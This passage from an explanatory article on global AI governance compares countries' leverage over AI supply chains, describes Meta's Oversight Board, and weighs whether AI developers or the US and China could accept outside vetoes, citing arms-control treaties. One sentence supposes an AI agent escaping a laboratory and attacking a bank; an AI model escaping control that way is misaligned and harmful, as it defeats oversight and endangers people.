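| Chip equipment and memory | The Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and Japan | Strong but slow, and these countries depend on American protection or technology |
| Minerals | Mostly China | Strong for China, weak for most others |
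| Energy and sites | Canada, Norway and the Gulf states | Weak |
| Joint action | Any group that includes large buyers and chip suppliers | Potentially the strongest, but no group has yet agreed to use it |

### A company that bound itself

Since 2020, Meta has let the Oversight Board, an outside body it set up, overrule its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The board's members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes.

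When Meta's Oversight Board rules on a post, Meta must restore it or take it down within seven days, unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes. Meta must respond to these within 60 days but need not adopt them.

A 2023 case shows the difference. Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, had posted a video threatening his opponents with violence. The board ordered Meta to remove the video, and Meta did. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months, but Meta declined.

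Meta has generally carried out the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. By the board's own count, Meta has also acted on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That figure overstates how much Meta has changed, because it includes partial changes, work in progress and things Meta says it was already doing. The board had issued only about 200 decisions by late 2025, on platforms with billions of posts. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first consulting the board.

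The board's decisions on single posts are binding, while its policy advice only requires a response. A frontier developer could easily copy the advisory role, but the power to make binding decisions would be much more valuable, since one decision about releasing a model can affect as many people as a whole policy on speech.

### Could a developer hand over a veto?

Company law would probably allow a public body to veto some of an AI company's decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where directors run a company unless its charter provides otherwise. The charter could create a special share with a veto over, for example, publishing a model's weights, and a public body could hold that share. Since 2025, the US government has held a similar "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, which lets it block decisions such as moving the headquarters.

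A company could also agree by contract to accept an assembly's decisions. In 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that an investment bank had signed a contract giving its founder too many vetoes over the board's decisions. Within months, state legislators changed the law to let companies make such contracts with shareholders. A global citizens' assembly would need a legal body, such as a trust, to own a share and sign the contract on its behalf.

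Some AI developers already limit their investors' control. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of its directors, and a safety committee at OpenAI's non-profit parent can halt a release. Neither body answers to the public, but both show that investors will fund a company that someone else can restrain.

A foreign veto would be harder to get past the US government, which reviews deals that give foreigners control over sensitive American companies and could block one that let a world assembly stop a release. It could also order a company to do something the assembly had forbidden. China's government holds small stakes with special rights in units of some Chinese technology companies, and seems even less likely to let foreigners hold such stakes.

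A veto would also bind only the company that granted it. Its shareholders might reasonably object to waiting while a rival releases a similar model. Sam Altman told the G7 leaders in June not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to Japan Today. A company can sincerely hold that view and still refuse to be the first to grant a veto. A developer might accept a veto that took effect only once its main competitors had granted the same one.

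### Can anyone bind the two leaders?

The record supports the sceptics. The United States and China have both defied binding rulings. The United States rejects global rules on AI in principle, and China has not said that it would accept being outvoted. Trump also believes that his country is at least a year ahead, which gives his government little reason to let inspectors in. He told reporters in September that when you are leading, "you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News.

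But each government worries about what the other might do or fail to prevent. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Bessent has also suggested discussing AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Neither country can deal with those dangers alone, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in Shenzhen can attack a bank in Chicago.

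This is good evidence that they want information about each other, but weaker evidence that they would accept limits, and it gives no sign that they want anyone else involved. Rivals can check each other without outside help, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under a 1987 treaty. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other, and no other country had a vote. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

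The treaty banning chemical weapons is more encouraging for those outside the most powerful states. It was due to take effect 180 days after the 65th country ratified it, and Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, before the United States or China had joined. Members would then restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and American manufacturers warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. Countries that missed the date would also have no part in setting up the inspection agency. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, and the United States and China both joined the next day.

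The United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so it gave up much less by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention than it would by slowing its AI developers. It also kept some control, because American law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Still, 65 mostly smaller states had set a deadline that the two powers chose to meet. A treaty on testing frontier models could draw in powerful states the same way if the EU, Japan and South Korea joined early and its members bought only from developers that accepted the tests.
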